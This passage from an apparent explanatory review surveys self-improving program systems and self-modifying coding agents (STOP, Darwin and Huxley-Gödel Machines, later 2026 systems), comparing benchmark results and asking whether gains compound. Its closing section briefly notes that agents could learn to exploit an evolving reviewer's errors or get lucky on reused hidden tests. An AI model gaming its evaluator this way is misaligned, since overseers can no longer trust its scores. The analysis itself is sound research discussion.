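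Schmidhuber tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In a week on an ordinary computer, OOPS could not solve puzzles with more than three disks. Schmidhuber then had it start with an easier exercise, writing a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. OOPS found a general solution in about seven hours, using a procedure that calls itself.

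When OOPS moved on to the puzzle, it found a program that raised the probabilities of the instructions in that earlier solution, then used them to build a method for any number of disks. The whole search took four days and solved puzzles with up to 30 disks, the largest of which requires more than a billion moves. Schmidhuber estimates that the exercise made the search about 1,000 times faster.

The program did improve its own search, but it made one large gain rather than a series of them. Schmidhuber also chose an exercise with a recursive solution, like the puzzle's, and gave the system special instructions for both. He expects useful pieces of code to become harder to find as the store of old programs grows.

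*Glass-Box Program Synthesis* (Christakopoulou and Kalai, 2018) describes a system closer to jacobt's format, because it reads the source code of each problem's scorer. The system generates practice problems, searches for short programs that solve them, and learns which pieces of code tend to suit which scorers, which guides the next round of search. After practice on number theory, it took 10 minutes to find a program for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, compared with at least 30 hours without learning.

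There was no clear improvement after four rounds when the practice problems came from one field, or after five when they came from several. Learning changed only the probabilities that guided the search. The programming language and the search procedure stayed fixed, and either may have limited the gains. Christakopoulou and Kalai point out that writing a better program-writer could itself be a scored problem, but they leave that for future work.

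### A program improver applied to itself

In the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), Zelikman and colleagues had a program improver improve its own code. The first, human-written version prompts a language model for several better versions of a program and returns the one with the highest score. They scored each new improver by the quality of the programs it produced on a practice task.

Each string in the practice task had ten bits and a label that depended on whether a hidden selection of those bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. Some of the labels were wrong. The program had to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the language model, average accuracy on 50 new cases rose over the first few rounds. While rewriting the improver, the model received only a general description of the scoring, not the practice task, so it couldn't tailor its code to that task.

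Zelikman and colleagues also took one of the better improvers, after four rounds, and tried it on five other tasks.

| Task | Score with the original improver | Score after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring distances between grids of text | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a list of logical conditions | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network in two | 58.7% | 74.2% |
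| The practice task without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |

This is good evidence of transfer to new programming tasks, though the last task is very similar to the practice task. But none of the five tasks involved improving an improver. We could test that by giving both versions the original code and comparing the improvers they produce. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that a version that is better at other tasks is not necessarily better at improving itself.

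Weaker language models show how the two abilities can differ. With GPT-3.5, average performance fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. One method GPT-3.5 generated was to replace pieces of text at random, with a small chance of changing each line. This did little harm to the short programs for the practice task but damaged the improver's own code. If each line had a 1% chance of damage, a 10-line program would have a 90% chance of staying intact, and a 100-line program only 37%.

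Average performance also fell with Mixtral, an openly available model, but more slowly, because most of its changes were small and harmless. In every run, STOP changed only the program that called the language model, for example by keeping several of the best answers and varying how random the model's suggestions were. The opposite results with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 suggest that the loop needs a capable model.

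### Scoring the ability to improve improvers

STOP uses success on ordinary tasks as a substitute for success at improving improvers. Scoring the latter directly seems circular, because a good improver of improvers is one that produces other good improvers of improvers. Zelikman and colleagues show how to avoid this circularity with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the scorer tests the program on ordinary tasks. If it lands tails, the program produces a successor, and the scorer tosses again for the successor. The coin eventually lands heads, and the score comes from a test on ordinary tasks.

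The definition is consistent, but applying it can require a huge amount of computation. To produce a successor, the program has to score several candidates, and each of those scores requires its own coin tosses. Suppose every program tests nine candidates. Each tail then leads to ten more scorings, nine for the candidates and one for the successor. The expected number of scorings is infinite unless the coin lands heads more than 90% of the time or a time limit stops the process. A coin that biased would give improving improvers less than a tenth of the weight in the score.

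Zelikman and colleagues also prove a bound for STOP's ordinary score that is much like the Occam bound, but it doesn't cover the improver's work on its own code.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

In 2021, Luke Metz and other researchers also built a neural-network optimizer that took part in its own training, using a method that keeps a population of candidates. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) mentions this optimizer as a forerunner of the system it presents, which improves coding agents. A coding agent is a language model with a program that lets it read, edit and run code.

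The Darwin Gödel Machine is named partly after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice and use tests instead. The system starts with one simple agent. In each of 80 rounds, it picks an earlier agent, favoring those that have high scores and have produced few new agents. The chosen agent studies records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, which creates a new agent. The system keeps every new agent that can still edit code, even if it scores lower than the agent it came from.

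Because testing is expensive, new agents first try only 10 tasks. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, agents that can still edit code then try 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the top two gets another 140. Testing all 80 agents on all 200 tasks would take 16,000 attempts, whereas the first two stages take at most 4,800. A run still takes about two weeks.

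The share of SWE-bench problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the share solved rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Selection on those 50 tasks probably explains part of the difference.

The new agents could view part of a file instead of all of it, make several attempts at a task, and use a language model to choose the best attempt. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether these changes helped elsewhere.

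| Test | Original agent | Best agent from the search |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with o3-mini as the language model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, after a search on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after a search on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The search on SWE-bench used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the first two rows show that the new program also works with other models. An agent developed only on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one developed on all of them. Zhang and colleagues take the results as evidence of general skill rather than overfitting.

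But transfer between the two benchmarks was uneven. The agent from the SWE-bench search made almost 90% of the gain on Polyglot that Polyglot's own agent made, while the figure in the other direction was only 15%. SWE-bench problems may require changes to several files, while most Polyglot tasks require writing only one, so practice on Polyglot may leave out skills that SWE-bench needs.

### Whether the gains compounded

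Rising scores alone don't show that self-improvement compounds, because even an improver that never changes can raise scores for a while. Self-improvement compounds if each new agent finds the next improvement faster or with fewer resources than its parent could have.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues had the original agent do all the modifying. This version improved early but its gains soon tapered off, while the self-modifying system kept improving and ended higher on both benchmarks. Getting better at coding therefore seems to have made the system better at modifying itself.

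But the fixed improver in this comparison was the simple agent that the search started from. A stronger test would give the original code to the final agent and see whether it reached 50% in fewer than 80 rounds. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains. The language model and the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents stayed fixed, so the system could improve only how an agent used its model.

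jacobt acknowledged that the 2012 loop is greedy, meaning that it accepts only immediate gains, but saw no reason why this would be insufficient. In the SWE-bench run, however, the line of agents leading to the best one included two that scored lower than their parents, and jacobt's loop would have rejected both. With only 60 tasks, a typical chance error is about six percentage points, so one or both drops may have been bad luck, but a greedy loop would still have lost the path to the best agent.

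A version of the system that always modified its latest agent did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder. This version also differed from jacobt's loop, because it kept any agent that could still edit code, even if the agent had become worse.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and other researchers designed the Huxley-Gödel Machine in 2025 to deal with the mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further improvement. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it measures that potential by combining the results of the agent and all its descendants, a group biologists call a clade.

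Suppose agent A solves 24 of 60 tasks and its descendants solve 90 of 300, while agent B solves 20 of 60 and its descendants solve 135 of 300. A has the higher score, but B ranks higher on the new measure because its clade (B and its descendants) has solved 43% of its tasks, compared with 32% for A's.

To choose which agent to modify next, the system draws a random success rate for each agent's clade from the range plausible given the clade's results, then picks the agent with the highest rate. A clade with few results has a wide range, so its agent still sometimes gets picked. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could do what a Gödel machine does. A real system has only estimates, and a new agent has no descendants to judge it by. The measure also relies on benchmark scores, so it doesn't show whether a clade would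 do well on other kinds of problems.

### Later systems

More recent scores are higher, but the agents used different language models. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on a set of 60 SWE-bench problems and 78.3% for a 2026 successor, the Mendel Gödel Machine, which used the newer model Qwen3.6. We can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from the better search. That would require running both searches with the same model and starting agent.

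Other successors let the system change more of itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that earlier systems work only to the extent that skill at coding matches skill at self-modification. An agent that gets better at coding tasks may also get better at rewriting its own program, but one that gets better at translating poems would have no obvious advantage in doing so. The paper combines the code that solves tasks and the code that modifies agents into one program, and lets the system edit all of it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains in several fields.

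The substitute scores that the 2012 commenter expected have also appeared. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent judges work on each Polyglot task before the system runs the full evaluation. The reviewer evolves with the coding agent, so its errors could affect which coding agents survive, and those agents could learn to exploit them. Another system, Dream-RSI, improves its search strategy on replays of its past discoveries. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), it leaves the underlying coding agent unchanged.

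AIDE², also from 2026, is stricter and keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. This makes the test harder to exploit, but a loop that reuses the same hidden problems many times can still select rewrites that scored well on them by luck.
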